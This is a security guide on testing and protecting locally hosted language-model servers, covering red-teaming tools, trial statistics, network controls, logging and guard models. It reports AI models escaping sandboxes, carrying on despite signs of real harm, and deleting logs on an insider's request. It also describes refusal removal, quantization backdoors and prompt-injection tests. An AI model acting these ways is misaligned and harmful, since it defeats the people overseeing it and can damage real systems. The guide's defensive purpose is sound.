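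In July, Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. Anthropic revised this view in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The revised account is more convincing because it rests on experiments as well as on what the model wrote about itself.

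Whichever account is right, a tester should isolate the network. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A sentence in a prompt doesn't isolate an environment, and here it may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the game.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside testers that also suit a small local test:

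- The test environment can connect only to the model's API, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- API keys stay outside the environment.
- The prompt names the permitted targets and actions, and states limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts about the environment.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution, since a model that can't reach its target may look for another one.
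- A monitor watches the run and ends it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

For a local endpoint, the simplest way to follow the first rule is to put a copy of the model on a separate virtual machine with no route to the internet or the office network. Before each run, the tester tries to reach a website, a numeric internet address and a machine on the office network from inside the virtual machine. All three attempts should fail. Testing only the website could mislead the tester, because a broken name lookup would block the website even if numeric addresses still worked.

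Even then, the isolation software may have a flaw. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Anthropic therefore also asks testers to let the model look for ways out before the test, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is a sensible precaution for a strong model with attack tools, but disconnecting the machine is probably enough for a small model that only answers questions.

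Reading the logs afterwards doesn't replace any of this. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other case as serious, but the four incidents had done their harm months earlier.

### Testing the model as it is deployed

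A developer's published safety score describes a particular model under particular conditions, but the endpoint's owner may be running a smaller copy with a different system prompt and tools attached. The test should therefore use the same model file, template, system prompt, settings and filters that users get, and send requests to the same address. If a chat application adds the system prompt, requests sent directly to Ollama will not include it.

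Quantization is one reason to test the exact file. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) compared compressed models with their originals on eight measures, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. Models stored at 4 bits per parameter mostly behaved like the originals, but those at 3 bits did clearly worse. This is mildly reassuring about the 4-bit copies on most home machines, although the models tested are now old and an average can hide a change in one kind of reply.

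Deliberate tampering is a more serious problem. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al., 2025) showed that someone can train a model to behave normally at full precision and badly after conversion to GGUF, the format Ollama loads. In one experiment, conversion raised the rate of insecure code by nearly 89 percentage points, which testing the full-precision model would not have revealed. The paper shows that a malicious publisher could do this, but it doesn't measure how many have.

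Some models on public sites have had their refusals deliberately removed. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) explains why this is easy. The study examined 13 open-weight chat models and found in each a single pattern of internal activity that accompanied refusals. Erasing the pattern made the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests but left nearly all of their other abilities intact. A tester can therefore detect the change by sending requests the model should refuse, but not by running an ordinary quality test.

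The tester should replace real tools with safe substitutes, such as an email function that only records what it would have sent. The tester can then put a unique made-up password in a dummy file and an instruction to send that password somewhere in another file. If the password appears in the recorded email, the prompt injection worked, and nobody has to interpret the model's wording to tell. A pass shows only that this instruction failed in this place, so the tester should vary both.

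### How automated attack tools work

Writing hundreds of attack prompts by hand is slow, so most testers use software. In these programs, an attack generator supplies prompts to the target, which is the model or application under test, and a judge decides whether each attack succeeded.

| Tool | Attack generator | Judge | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak (NVIDIA) | A large library of "probes", mostly ready-made prompts | "Detectors", from word searches to trained classifiers | Mostly single |
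| PyRIT (Microsoft) | Stored prompts, or a model that writes new ones, with "converters" that translate or disguise them | "Scorers", often another model | Single and multiple |
| promptfoo | Prompts written to suit the application's stated purpose | Fixed rules or a grading model | Single and multiple |

garak, PyRIT and promptfoo are open source and can send requests to an OpenAI-compatible API, so they work with most local servers. garak is the easiest to start with, because one command runs a standard set of attacks. PyRIT is a programming library and suits testers who want to design their own attacks. promptfoo reads its tests from a configuration file, so the tests are easy to repeat after every change to an application. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is better for testing agents, because it can run whole tasks in a sandbox and score the outcome. The tools change often,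 and a new release may contain different attacks or a different judge, so testers can compare scores over time only if they record the version and use it again.

Suppose a shop's chatbot has a secret discount code in its system prompt. In single-turn mode, the tool sends 300 separate requests for the code and the judge searches each reply for it. In multi-turn mode, an attacking model sends a request and, if refused, tries another approach, perhaps asking about the shop's promotions in general. The judge checks every reply, and the conversation ends when the code appears or after a fixed number of turns. Multi-turn tests expose some weaknesses that single prompts miss, as Cisco's tests of open-weight models showed. However, they take longer, and their results depend on how good the attacking model is, so passing a test against a weak one is little evidence that the endpoint is secure.

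If the attacking model and the judge run on a hosting company's computers, the target's replies leave the owner's machine, along with any private text they contain. A target that is a `:cloud` entry or a gateway to a paid provider sends the attack prompts to a company that hasn't agreed to the test and may suspend the owner's account. Running all three models locally avoids both problems, though a small local judge will make more mistakes.

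Even large judge models make mistakes. A judge that searches for phrases such as "I can't" will count a reply as safe if the model apologises and then gives the harmful answer. Another judge may count a refusal as harmful because it discusses the dangerous subject. A weak model can also agree to help and then produce nonsense. The tester should decide before the run whether that counts as a failure, based on what the owner is worried about.

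### What no failures means

Suppose a model passes 300 independent trials. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of passing all 300 is (1 − p)^300, by the same reasoning as for an agent's steps. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a test has 300 trials, a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all of them about once in 20 tests. When no trial fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, which is about 10% for 30 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

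This works only if the trials are independent. As with the repeated situations in Trajectory Labs' tests, 30 prompts sent ten times each may amount to only 30 trials, which gives a bound of about 10% instead of 1%. The clearest case is when the owner has turned off randomness in the model's replies. A ten-turn conversation also counts as one trial.

What counts as a trial matters even more for agents. Small risks add up over a long task, so each trial should be a whole task, not a single step. Testing steps one at a time doesn't save work. If steps are independent, showing that a 2,000-step task goes wrong less than 1% of the time takes about 600,000 steps without a failure, which is as much work as 300 whole tasks.

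The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test. A model that resists 300 English prompts from garak may fail when someone writes in Welsh.

Repeating a test until it passes makes the result meaningless. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. If the owner runs that test five times and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one run will be clean is about 90%. Setting the number of trials and the pass mark in advance prevents this, as does reporting every run.

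### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it correctly passes. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity marks 12% of replies as failures. The true rate is:

(observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 0.082

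The model's real failure rate is therefore about 8.2%, or about 82 of 1,000 replies. The judge catches 74 of these failures and wrongly flags about 46 of the 918 acceptable replies. These add up to the 120 failures it reported, more than a third of which are false alarms.

When real failures are rare, false alarms can account for all the failures reported. The same judge would mark 5% of a perfect model's replies as failures. If it marked 4%, the formula would give a negative failure rate, so the test couldn't distinguish the model from one that never fails. A person should then read every marked reply, as the number is usually manageable.

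The tester has to measure the judge's accuracy on replies that people have labelled, ideally from the same model and the same attacks. A small sample makes the correction unreliable. If the 95% specificity comes from 100 acceptable replies, five of which the judge got wrong, the true specificity could be between about 89% and 98%. The corrected failure rate could then be between about 1% and 12%, even before allowing for chance in the main test. Labelling 1,000 acceptable replies would narrow these ranges considerably, and for many owners that is a better use of time than running more attacks.

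The judge's accuracy also matters when it reports no failures. If it detects only half of real failures, 300 trials with none reported give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2% instead of 1%.

Comparing two versions of a model takes more trials than people tend to expect. Suppose the original fails 15 of 300 prompts (5%) and the quantized copy fails 24 of another 300 (8%). The 95% range for the difference runs from the copy being about one percentage point better to seven points worse, so chance could explain the gap. Giving both versions the same prompts helps, because the tester can then focus on reading the replies side by side where the results differ.

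## Controlling who and what can reach the model

No single control covers every threat to a model server, so owners need several. Network controls are usually the cheapest and most effective.

### Keeping other machines out

The simplest control is to keep Ollama on the loopback address, so that outsiders can't use the model, change it or exploit a flaw in its API. According to Ollama's *FAQ*, this is the default unless the owner sets `OLLAMA_HOST`. Staying on loopback also keeps on Ollama's Host check, which protects against DNS rebinding. Other programs and accounts on the same computer can still reach the server, and a tunnel or proxy can bring in outside requests.

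With Docker, the owner has to restrict the published port instead. Writing `127.0.0.1:11434:11434` in place of `11434:11434` makes the port available only on the host. The owner can also make Docker default to `127.0.0.1` when no address is given, but this requires changing one setting for its built-in network and another for networks that users create, including those made by Docker Compose. Neither setting affects Swarm, Docker's system for running containers across several machines, which always publishes ports on every address.

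Docker also needs to be recent. Version 28.0.0 stopped neighbouring machines from reaching ports published on the loopback address, but a later bug partly undid this. According to BellSoft's *CVE-2025-54388*, reloading the Linux firewall service firewalld in versions 28.2.0 to 28.3.2 could open those ports to machines with a network route to Docker's internal network. Version 28.3.3 fixed the bug.

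People who need the model from elsewhere can use a VPN, which connects chosen devices over an encrypted private network. In WireGuard, a common VPN program, each device has its own key, and the server doesn't answer devices it doesn't know, so a scanner gets no reply. *Remote Ollama access via Tailscale or WireGuard, no public ports* describes Ollama listening either on the loopback address or on the server's VPN address. The second option is simpler, but it turns off the Host check, so a malicious page open on any connected laptop could reach the server. Putting a proxy on the VPN address and keeping Ollama behind it on the loopback address avoids this problem. A VPN doesn't protect the server from an infected laptop that is allowed to connect.

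### A login, separate keys and a short list of routes

A proxy can check who sent a request and what they are asking for before forwarding it. It should accept only HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that nobody along the way can read the key or the prompt. vLLM's developers and OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, the documentation for another model server, recommend the same arrangement.

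vLLM can check a key itself, but its developers warn owners not to rely on that alone. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) records a flaw that let callers use the API without the key in every version from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. vLLM's documentation also lists `/inference/v1/generate` both as a protected route and as a way around the key. If a proxy blocks that route, the owner doesn't need to know which description is right.

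Two common proxy settings need care. The hosting company centron explains that the proxy has to rewrite the Host header to a local address, or Ollama may refuse the request. Every forwarded request then looks local, so the proxy has to do the checking that Ollama no longer can. The second setting determines which websites may read the server's replies in a browser. TeamLab's *Configuring Ollama with CORS* warns about a configuration that approves whichever site is asking and lets it use the visitor's login, so any website could send authenticated requests. The danger is greatest when the browser stores the login, since a web page can't normally use a key saved in a separate program.

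Each user should have their own key, so that the owner can cancel one without disrupting everyone else. AulendurForge describes a gateway that limits each key to certain routes and stores only hashes, which can't easily be turned back into the keys. Kaspersky prefers short-lived tokens issued by a login system, because a stolen token soon stops working. That makes sense for a company that already has such a system, but a team of ten can probably manage with ordinary keys, as long as someone cancels them when a person leaves.

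Separate keys don't completely separate users' data. When two prompts begin with the same text, vLLM reuses its processing of that text, so the second prompt gets a faster reply. A user could guess how a colleague's prompt begins and check the guess by timing the reply. In research cited by vLLM, reply times distinguished reused text from new text almost perfectly (a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when prompts shared only their first eight tokens. Attaching a secret random value, called a cache salt, to each user's requests prevents this because vLLM then reuses work only between requests with the same salt. Salting makes the server less efficient and is unnecessary when only one person uses it.

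The proxy should forward only the routes that people need. Most chat programs need only the model list and one chat route. Nobody can then download, create, copy or delete models through the proxy, even with a stolen key.

Allowing only specific routes is safer than allowing everything under `/v1`. On vLLM, if the owner has enabled the feature, that prefix can include a route that loads an adapter, a small file that changes how a model behaves. Blocking only specific routes is also risky, because an update can add a route that isn't on the list.

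### Limits on requests and spending

By default, Ollama handles one request per model at a time and queues up to 512. If each takes 30 seconds, a runaway program can fill the queue with more than four hours of work. The owner can shorten the queue with `OLLAMA_MAX_QUEUE`, but everyone shares it, so the same program could still fill it and Ollama would reject other people's requests.

The proxy or gateway has to enforce any per-user limit. Limiting how many requests a user can have open at once usually works better than limiting requests per minute, because a long reply can take many times as long as a short one.

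Ollama's FAQ gives 4,096 tokens as the default context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Callers can request a larger window through Ollama's own routes, which uses more memory. OpenAI's request format has no field for changing the window size or keeping a model in memory indefinitely, so allowing only the OpenAI-compatible chat route should prevent callers from doing either.

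Small requests can also use a lot of memory. vLLM lets callers send text already converted into numbers and compressed, so a few hundred bytes could expand to hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM rejects anything that would expand beyond about two gigabytes, unless the owner removes the limit by setting it to 0.

If the server passes requests to a paid account, the owner should set a spending limit with the provider as well as in the gateway, because someone who steals the provider's key can bypass the gateway.

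### What the server can reach and read

Restricting a server's outbound connections (egress) stops it from downloading models from an attacker's registry or uploading data there. Cornelißen recommends allowing only the registries the owner uses. A rented server should also be unable to reach the cloud provider's metadata service unless it needs to.

Docker can place a container on an internal network with no route to the internet. The container can still reach services on the host that listen on every address, unless the owner also uses Docker's `isolated` mode. Limits on outbound connections don't stop an intruder from putting stolen data in the server's ordinary reply, as the credential-stealing program that InferD captured would have done.

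Anyone who needs only local models can turn off Ollama's cloud features by setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` for the service and restarting it. Ollama's log then shows `Ollama cloud disabled: true`. Turning off the cloud features prevents strangers from using the owner's cloud allowance and staff from sending documents to a cloud model by mistake, but it also disables Ollama's web search.

A model server should run without administrator rights, so that an intruder who takes it over can't control the whole machine. The standard Linux installer gives Ollama its own Linux user account. That account still has to read the models and the private key that identifies the server to Ollama, so limiting its rights doesn't protect them. An owner who never uses cloud or private models can avoid linking the key to an Ollama account.

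The owner should keep other secrets off the server where possible. When vLLM runs across several machines with the Ray system, it copies nearly all the main program's environment variables to the other machines. A cloud password stored in one of those variables can therefore end up on every machine. The owner can list variables that vLLM shouldn't copy, or keep passwords in a separate secrets manager.

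### Giving tools less power

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from other countries, gives the example of an agent that installs security patches. Its owner allows it to write anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the insider does not.

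A tool that could only install patches would have prevented this, as would checking the requester's own rights before each action. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because an intruder could use an approval that is no longer appropriate. They recommend that agents be unable to write to logs or change their own permissions.

A local agent's tools usually run on the user's computer, so the owner has to restrict them there. A coding agent can work in a container that holds only one project, with a password that opens only that project's repository. Kaspersky also recommends separate tokens for the model and for the tools, so that stealing one doesn't give access to both. These limits don't stop prompt injection, and an agent with permission to send email can still send the wrong email, so actions like that also need approval.

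### Updates and model files

Ollama downloads updates automatically on Mac and Windows and asks the user to restart. On Linux, which shared servers often run, the server's owner has to run the installation script again to update it. Someone should be responsible for doing this and for updating Docker and the proxy.

Model files also need checking. The agencies recommend using components from trusted sources and keeping a list of approved ones, partly because attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to real ones. The same precaution makes sense for models. An owner can download a model on a separate machine, test it there, and copy the file to the server, which then needs no access to a registry. Comparing digests can confirm that the file hasn't changed, but not that the original was safe.

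### What each control stops

These ratings assume the owner has set up each control correctly. "Tampering" means changing the models that other people use, and an insider is someone with a valid login.

| Control | Stranger's use | Tampering | Software flaw | Browser attack | Prompt injection | Insider misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback address only | Blocks | Blocks | Reduces | Blocks | – | – |
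| Docker port on loopback | Blocks | Blocks | Reduces | – | – | – |
| Private network or VPN | Blocks | Reduces | Reduces | – | – | – |
| Proxy with login and HTTPS | Blocks | Reduces | Reduces | Blocks | – | – |
| Separate key for each user | Reduces | Reduces | – | – | – | Reduces |
| Only the necessary routes | – | Blocks | Reduces | Reduces | – | Reduces |
| Limits on use and spending | Reduces | – | – | – | – | Reduces |
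| Restricted outgoing connections | – | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | – |
| Cloud models switched off | Reduces | – | – | – | – | Reduces |
| No administrator rights or stored secrets | – | – | Reduces | – | – | – |
| Least access for tools | – | Reduces | – | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Updates | – | – | Reduces | Reduces | – | – |
| Checked model files | – | Reduces | Reduces | – | – | – |

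Only two of the thirteen controls affect prompt injection, and neither blocks it. The rule for outgoing connections has to apply to the machine where the tools run, which may not be the model server.

### Ten people sharing one server

Suppose a ten-person firm runs Ollama on an office Linux machine. The server listens on 0.0.0.0, and someone has forwarded port 11434 at the router so that staff can work from home. The first line below shows the original request path, and the second shows the path after the firm secures the server.

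```
Before: any device -> internet or office network -> Ollama (every route)
After:  staff laptop -> VPN -> proxy -> Ollama on 127.0.0.1 (chosen routes)
```

At first, anyone on the internet or any visitor on the office Wi-Fi can use or delete the models, and so could a malicious web page open on any laptop in the office. The firm then closes the forwarded port, returns Ollama to the loopback address, turns off the cloud features, and installs a VPN and a proxy.

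A question from a member of staff now goes through these steps:

1. The laptop connects through the VPN. The server's firewall accepts requests for the model only from VPN devices, and only on the proxy's port.
2. The proxy decrypts the HTTPS request and checks the key. If the key is missing or wrong, it refuses the request.
3. The proxy checks whether that key can use the requested route.
4. If the person already has two requests open, the proxy refuses a third.
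5. The proxy forwards the request to Ollama at 127.0.0.1 and passes the reply back piece by piece.

Each of the twelve keys allows two open requests, so at most 24 can be open at once. If each takes 30 seconds, nobody waits more than about 12 minutes. Two of the keys are extras for the two developers' coding agents, and the administrator can cancel these keys separately.

| Person | Routes through the proxy | Access to the server itself |
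|---|---|---|
| Seven office staff | `/v1/models`, `/v1/chat/completions` | None |
| Two developers | The same, plus `/v1/embeddings`; their agents' keys allow only `/v1/messages` | None |
| One administrator | The same as office staff | Downloads, creates and deletes models after logging in over SSH |
| Everyone else | None | None |

The administrator manages models over SSH, an encrypted way to log in to another computer, so the proxy doesn't need to expose the management routes to anyone.

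Some programs can't send a key. Adobe's *Ollama embedding model configuration options* describes settings with no field for a key and notes that security depends on network access. If a developer needs such a program, the proxy can accept embedding requests without a key from the VPN address of the developer's laptop. Any other program on the laptop could then send embedding requests without a key, but it couldn't change the models.

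The new setup doesn't prevent everything. A coding agent that reads a poisoned file can still damage whatever it can reach on the developer's laptop. Staff can still ask the model for something harmful, and an intruder who takes over the administrator's account can replace the models. If the firm has time for only one change, it should close the forwarded port, because that takes minutes and shuts out the largest group of possible intruders.

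### What official and expert bodies recommend

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the guidance on agents on 1 May with its co-authors, the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It is a more useful starting point for agents than CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), which covered AI systems in general.

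The agencies recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This is a serious restriction for the many people who choose local models because their documents are sensitive. It applies to agents, though, and a local model that only answers questions about a document carries much less risk.

For network design, the agencies refer readers to guidance on zero trust from NIST, the US standards institute. Under zero trust, a system checks each request, even if it comes from inside the network. In 2025, Germany's BSI and its French counterpart ANSSI applied the idea to language models in *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, which includes authentication and sandboxing. Ollama, by contrast, trusts any request from the same machine. This is reasonable on one person's laptop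 but unsuitable for a shared server, so the ten-person firm needs keys as well as a VPN.

OWASP (2026), a non-profit group that publishes lists of software risks, updated its top ten for language-model applications in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, then disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency" (giving a model too much power to act), followed by supply chain risks, poisoned models and unbounded consumption. The list has no category for a missing login, probably because that is an ordinary security failure rather than one specific to language models. An owner who used only this list could therefore overlook missing logins, the main reason strangers can use exposed Ollama servers.

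The sources agree on limiting access and giving agents as few permissions as possible. New Business, a British business website, gives similar advice and adds that agents should have access only "for the shortest time required". vLLM, OpenVINO, Kaspersky, and Xie and colleagues all recommend restricting network access and putting authentication in front of a shared server.

The evidence for this advice is uneven. Keeping a server off the internet has the best support, because direct attacks from outside depend on reaching it and decoys attract visitors quickly. The Raspberry Pi decoy that Kaspersky describes received its first probes about an hour after Shodan found it. The evidence for filtering by internet providers is indirect. In large networks in India, China and the United States, Xie and colleagues found 3.5 million devices with an open web service on port 8080 in 2021 but only 78,000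 in 2025, even though they found nearly five times as many devices overall in 2025. They infer that providers tightened their filters, but the later scan covered only part of each network and the study didn't observe the filters directly.

The vLLM timing attack is well measured, but the measurements don't show how often anyone uses it. The agencies support their advice on permissions with reasoning and invented scenarios, and give no figures for how many incidents it prevents. The reasoning is convincing, because an agent can't delete a file it has no access to. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first even though there are relatively few recorded cases. The ranking is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of what most often goes wrong, though many victims may keep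 no record that would reveal an attack.

### Whether a login should be on by default

The ten-person example would take less effort if Ollama could check logins itself. GreenGeeks, a hosting company, reports that Ollama's maintainers have declined to add authentication, but doesn't give their reasons.

There is a good argument for not requiring an API key when the model is used on a single machine. Ollama already accepts only local connections by default, and a key stored on the same computer would do little against malware that can read the user's files. A compulsory key would also add a step for beginners and break programs like Adobe's that have nowhere to enter one.

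The argument for a default login is that many people who change the listening address don't add protection. SentinelLABS argues that owners should give these servers the same authentication and network controls as any other service that outsiders can reach. Open WebUI requires an account unless the owner turns this off, and Intruder found hardly any public copies without a login. This suggests that most people keep a login that is on by default, although Open WebUI is designed for several users, so its owners may be more willing to accept one than Ollama's would be.

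The login would need a different random key for each installation, because some owners never change a shared default, as Wiz found with LiteLLM.

As a compromise, Ollama could require a key only when it listens beyond the loopback address. Redis, a widely used database, has had a similar protection since 2016. It answers only local programs if it has no password and still has its default network settings. People who use Ollama on one computer would notice no change, but anyone who set `OLLAMA_HOST` to 0.0.0.0 would have to choose a key or deliberately turn the protection off. The key requirement would also have stopped a web page from altering the model in NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which started Ollama on that address.

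Docker made a comparable change in version 28, which blocks outside traffic to ports that the owner hasn't published. Docker offers a way to restore the old behaviour and expected most users not to notice a difference. Ollama's change would be more disruptive, because existing shared servers would stop working for clients without a key. Ollama could reduce the disruption by first showing a warning for several releases.

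The compromise would miss servers exposed through a tunnel or proxy on the same machine, because Ollama would still listen only on the loopback address. It would also inconvenience people who run Ollama in a container for their own use, since the server has to listen more widely inside the container. It would help existing exposed servers slowly because so many run old versions. These are reasons to keep the other controls, but they don't outweigh the benefit of protecting new servers when their owners open them to a network.

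## Logging, automated monitoring and human review

Logins and firewalls don't show what permitted users and their agents do with a model. If a coding agent uploads a password file, its requests come from an authorized laptop with a valid key. The owner can discover the upload only from a record of what the agent requested and did, and most model servers don't keep one unless someone changes a setting.

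### What model servers record by default

Ollama normally logs one line per request, with the time, the route, the caller's address and a code for success or failure, but not the prompt or the reply. According to Ollama's *Troubleshooting*, the log is a file on Mac and Windows, part of the system journal on Linux, and part of the container's output under Docker. Docker deletes that output along with the container, so updating Ollama by replacing the container erases the old log. Some users turn on Ollama's debug mode to record prompts, but Ollama doesn't guarantee in its documentation that this will work.

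vLLM also records each request's address and route by default, but not its content. Turning on `--enable-log-requests` isn't enough to change this. At the normal log level, as vLLM explains, that option adds only the request's ID and settings. The prompt appears only if the owner also sets `VLLM_LOGGING_LEVEL` to DEBUG, and replies need another option. In *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user who had turned on both options could find the replies but no prompts. The user had set `VLLM_LOG_LEVEL`, which is not the name in the documentation, and an automated assistant repeated the wrong name in its answer. That probably explains the missing prompts.

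llama.cpp's server records general information but, according to Debian's *llama-server*, writes it to a file only if the owner names one. LM Studio's *lms log stream* describes a command that displays the exact text going into and out of the model. Whatever the software, an owner can check the log by sending a distinctive sentence through the server and then searching for it.

Red Hat's *vLLM arguments reference* suggests turning off the access log, which lists addresses and routes, to reduce log volume in production. If the owner has no gateway, this would remove the only record of who used the server. vLLM can instead omit only the routine health checks, which saves much of the space and keeps the other entries.

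The recorded address can also be wrong. Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that Docker's port publishing can replace every caller's address with that of Docker's own gateway. No error appears, and the log looks complete. A sample record from the gateway vendor Kong may have the same problem. It lists the client as 192.168.65.1, an address that Docker Desktop commonly uses internally. An owner can check for this substitution by connecting from a phone and comparing the phone's public address with the one in the log.

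### What a useful record contains

| What to record | What the owner can learn from it | Best place to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, route, result and token counts | When and how heavily someone used the server | Gateway or model server |
| Key and network address | Who sent the request | Gateway |
| Model name and digest | Whether someone replaced the model | Model server |
| Full conversation, with the system prompt | What the caller wanted and how the model replied | Gateway |
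| Final text that enters the model | Whether the template added hidden instructions | Model server |
| Tool requests, approvals and results | What the agent tried to do and what happened | Agent program |
| Outgoing connections | Where data may have gone | Firewall |

A gateway is the most convenient place to start logging because it handles both the login and the messages. But its log omits requests that a program on the same machine sends straight to the model server. It also omits anything the server adds later, such as the hidden instruction that Itach and Luz put in a model's template.

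Tools run in the client, so a tool request in the gateway's log doesn't prove that the tool ran. The next request usually contains the result, but a malicious client can fake it. The agent program's log is better evidence if the agent can't edit it. Sending each entry immediately to a second machine protects the entries already sent if an intruder later takes over the first machine.

The owner must also be able to match entries from different logs. vLLM can return an ID with each reply, and NVIDIA describes a similar identifier for its Dynamo server. If the agent program stores the same ID, an investigator can trace a deleted file to the turn that requested the deletion.

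Full conversations take up more space than one might expect because the client resends the history with each request. Suppose an agent's task has 200 turns and each adds 2 kilobytes of text. The last request alone contains 400 kilobytes, and all the requests together contain about 40 megabytes:

2 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 2 × 20,100 = 40,200 kilobytes

Storing only the new messages takes 400 kilobytes, a hundredth of the space needed to store every request in full. The logging program should still compare the resent history with the stored copy, because a difference means the client trimmed or rewrote the history.

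Some gateways let callers decide whether a request appears in the log. Cloudflare documents a header that reverses its gateway's logging setting for one request. This helps a user sending something private, but an insider could use it to hide misuse. An owner who relies on the log has to control who can send the header.

### A common format for model traffic

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines shared formats for monitoring data, so that records from different programs can be combined. Its basic unit is a span, which describes one operation with a start and an end.

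If someone asks an agent about the weather in Paris, the first span covers the request in which the model returns a call to a weather tool. The second covers the client running that tool, and the third covers the request that sends the result to the model and returns its answer. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines names for the recorded details, such as `gen_ai.request.model` for the requested model and `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` for the number of input tokens.

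By default, these spans leave out prompts, replies, tool inputs and tool results. The owner can store this content in the spans, or store it separately and put only a reference in the spans. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data, because the owner can then give technicians access to timings and errors but not to conversations.

The conventions were designed more for running software than for investigating misuse, so an owner has to fill some gaps. The fields for a model request don't include the caller, so the gateway must add the user or key. The conversation ID appears only if the program has one available. Monitoring systems also often keep only a random fraction of spans to save space, so they could discard a request an investigator needs.

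The field names may still change because the conventions, which now have their own repository, are still in development, according to TrueFoundry's *opentelemetry genai semantic conventions*, which advises paying attention to versions when adopting them. A program may also keep using the old names until its owner opts in to the new ones. An alert that searches for a renamed field would stop working without an error, so operators should check after each update that a test message still triggers every important alert.

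### Signs worth an alert

| Sign | Does the owner need message content? | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for models that nobody installed | No, only the model's name | A program with an old setting |
| Attempts to create, copy, download or delete models | No | The administrator's own work |
| Use at odd hours or a sudden rise in use | No | An agent working overnight |
| Very long prompts | No, only token counts | A coding agent or a long document |
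| Many short requests | No, only token counts | A health check |
| Repeated sums, riddles or greetings | Yes | Someone testing a new program |
| Unexpected outgoing connections | No | An update or a new tool |
| Passwords or keys in replies | Yes | An example key in documentation |
| A log that stops or has a gap | No | A restart or a full disk |

Most of these alerts don't require storing conversations. The best one for a small server is probably an alert for requests that name a model the server doesn't have, because regular users rarely send them. The attack program that Clark describes requested three commercial models from an Ollama server that couldn't run them, so this alert would have detected it without any analysis of the prompts.

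Long prompts are weaker evidence of misuse. The Strix instructions sent to Zenity Labs' decoy were very long, but a legitimate coding agent can send as much text after reading a few large files. An alert on prompt length is more useful if it also takes into account which key was used, since a prompt that would be routine for a developer's agent would be unusually long for office staff.

Clark also recommends watching for signs of attack tools in the content, including instructions that require replies in a strict format. Many ordinary programs also require a strict format because they process replies automatically. This sign alone would therefore produce many false alarms, though it could help when combined with an unknown address and a rise in use.

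An owner without content logs may see very little. Clark points out that the owner of the hijacked server would have noticed only higher computing use and an open port.

A program can find secrets in replies by searching for the fixed prefixes that many services give their keys. The credential-stealing program that Hammouchi and Lenzini captured looked for about two dozen such formats, and defenders can use the same approach. The search has to cover every reply from the gateway, not just text from a model, because that program hid its results in the description of a supposed tool. The search would still miss encoded secrets. Defenders can also plant a fake key in a file and set an alert for its use, which could reveal a theft even if the key was encoded when it left the server.

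### Checking content with a guard model

Word searches can find a key but are poor at recognising a request for help with fraud. A guard model is a language model trained to classify messages as acceptable or harmful. The monitoring program gives it the conversation and a list of forbidden categories, and it returns a classification. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, outputs "safe" or "unsafe", with a code for the category. The program can also use the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as a score and raise an alert when it reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but produces more false alarms.

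Guard models can run on the owner's hardware, so the messages don't have to leave it. Ollama's library includes Llama Guard 3 in versions with one billion and eight billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) instead reads a policy written by the owner and reasons about each message. This makes it slower, but the owner can change the rules without retraining the model.

In Meta's own English tests, the guard model Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 11% of acceptable ones (Llama Guard 4 model card, 2025). Test sets usually contain many borderline messages, so the false-alarm rate in an ordinary office is probably lower. Owners should measure this rate on their own traffic before relying on the model.

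Automated monitoring has had better results on hosted systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, tested checks on prompts and replies against 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The checks reduced the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%.

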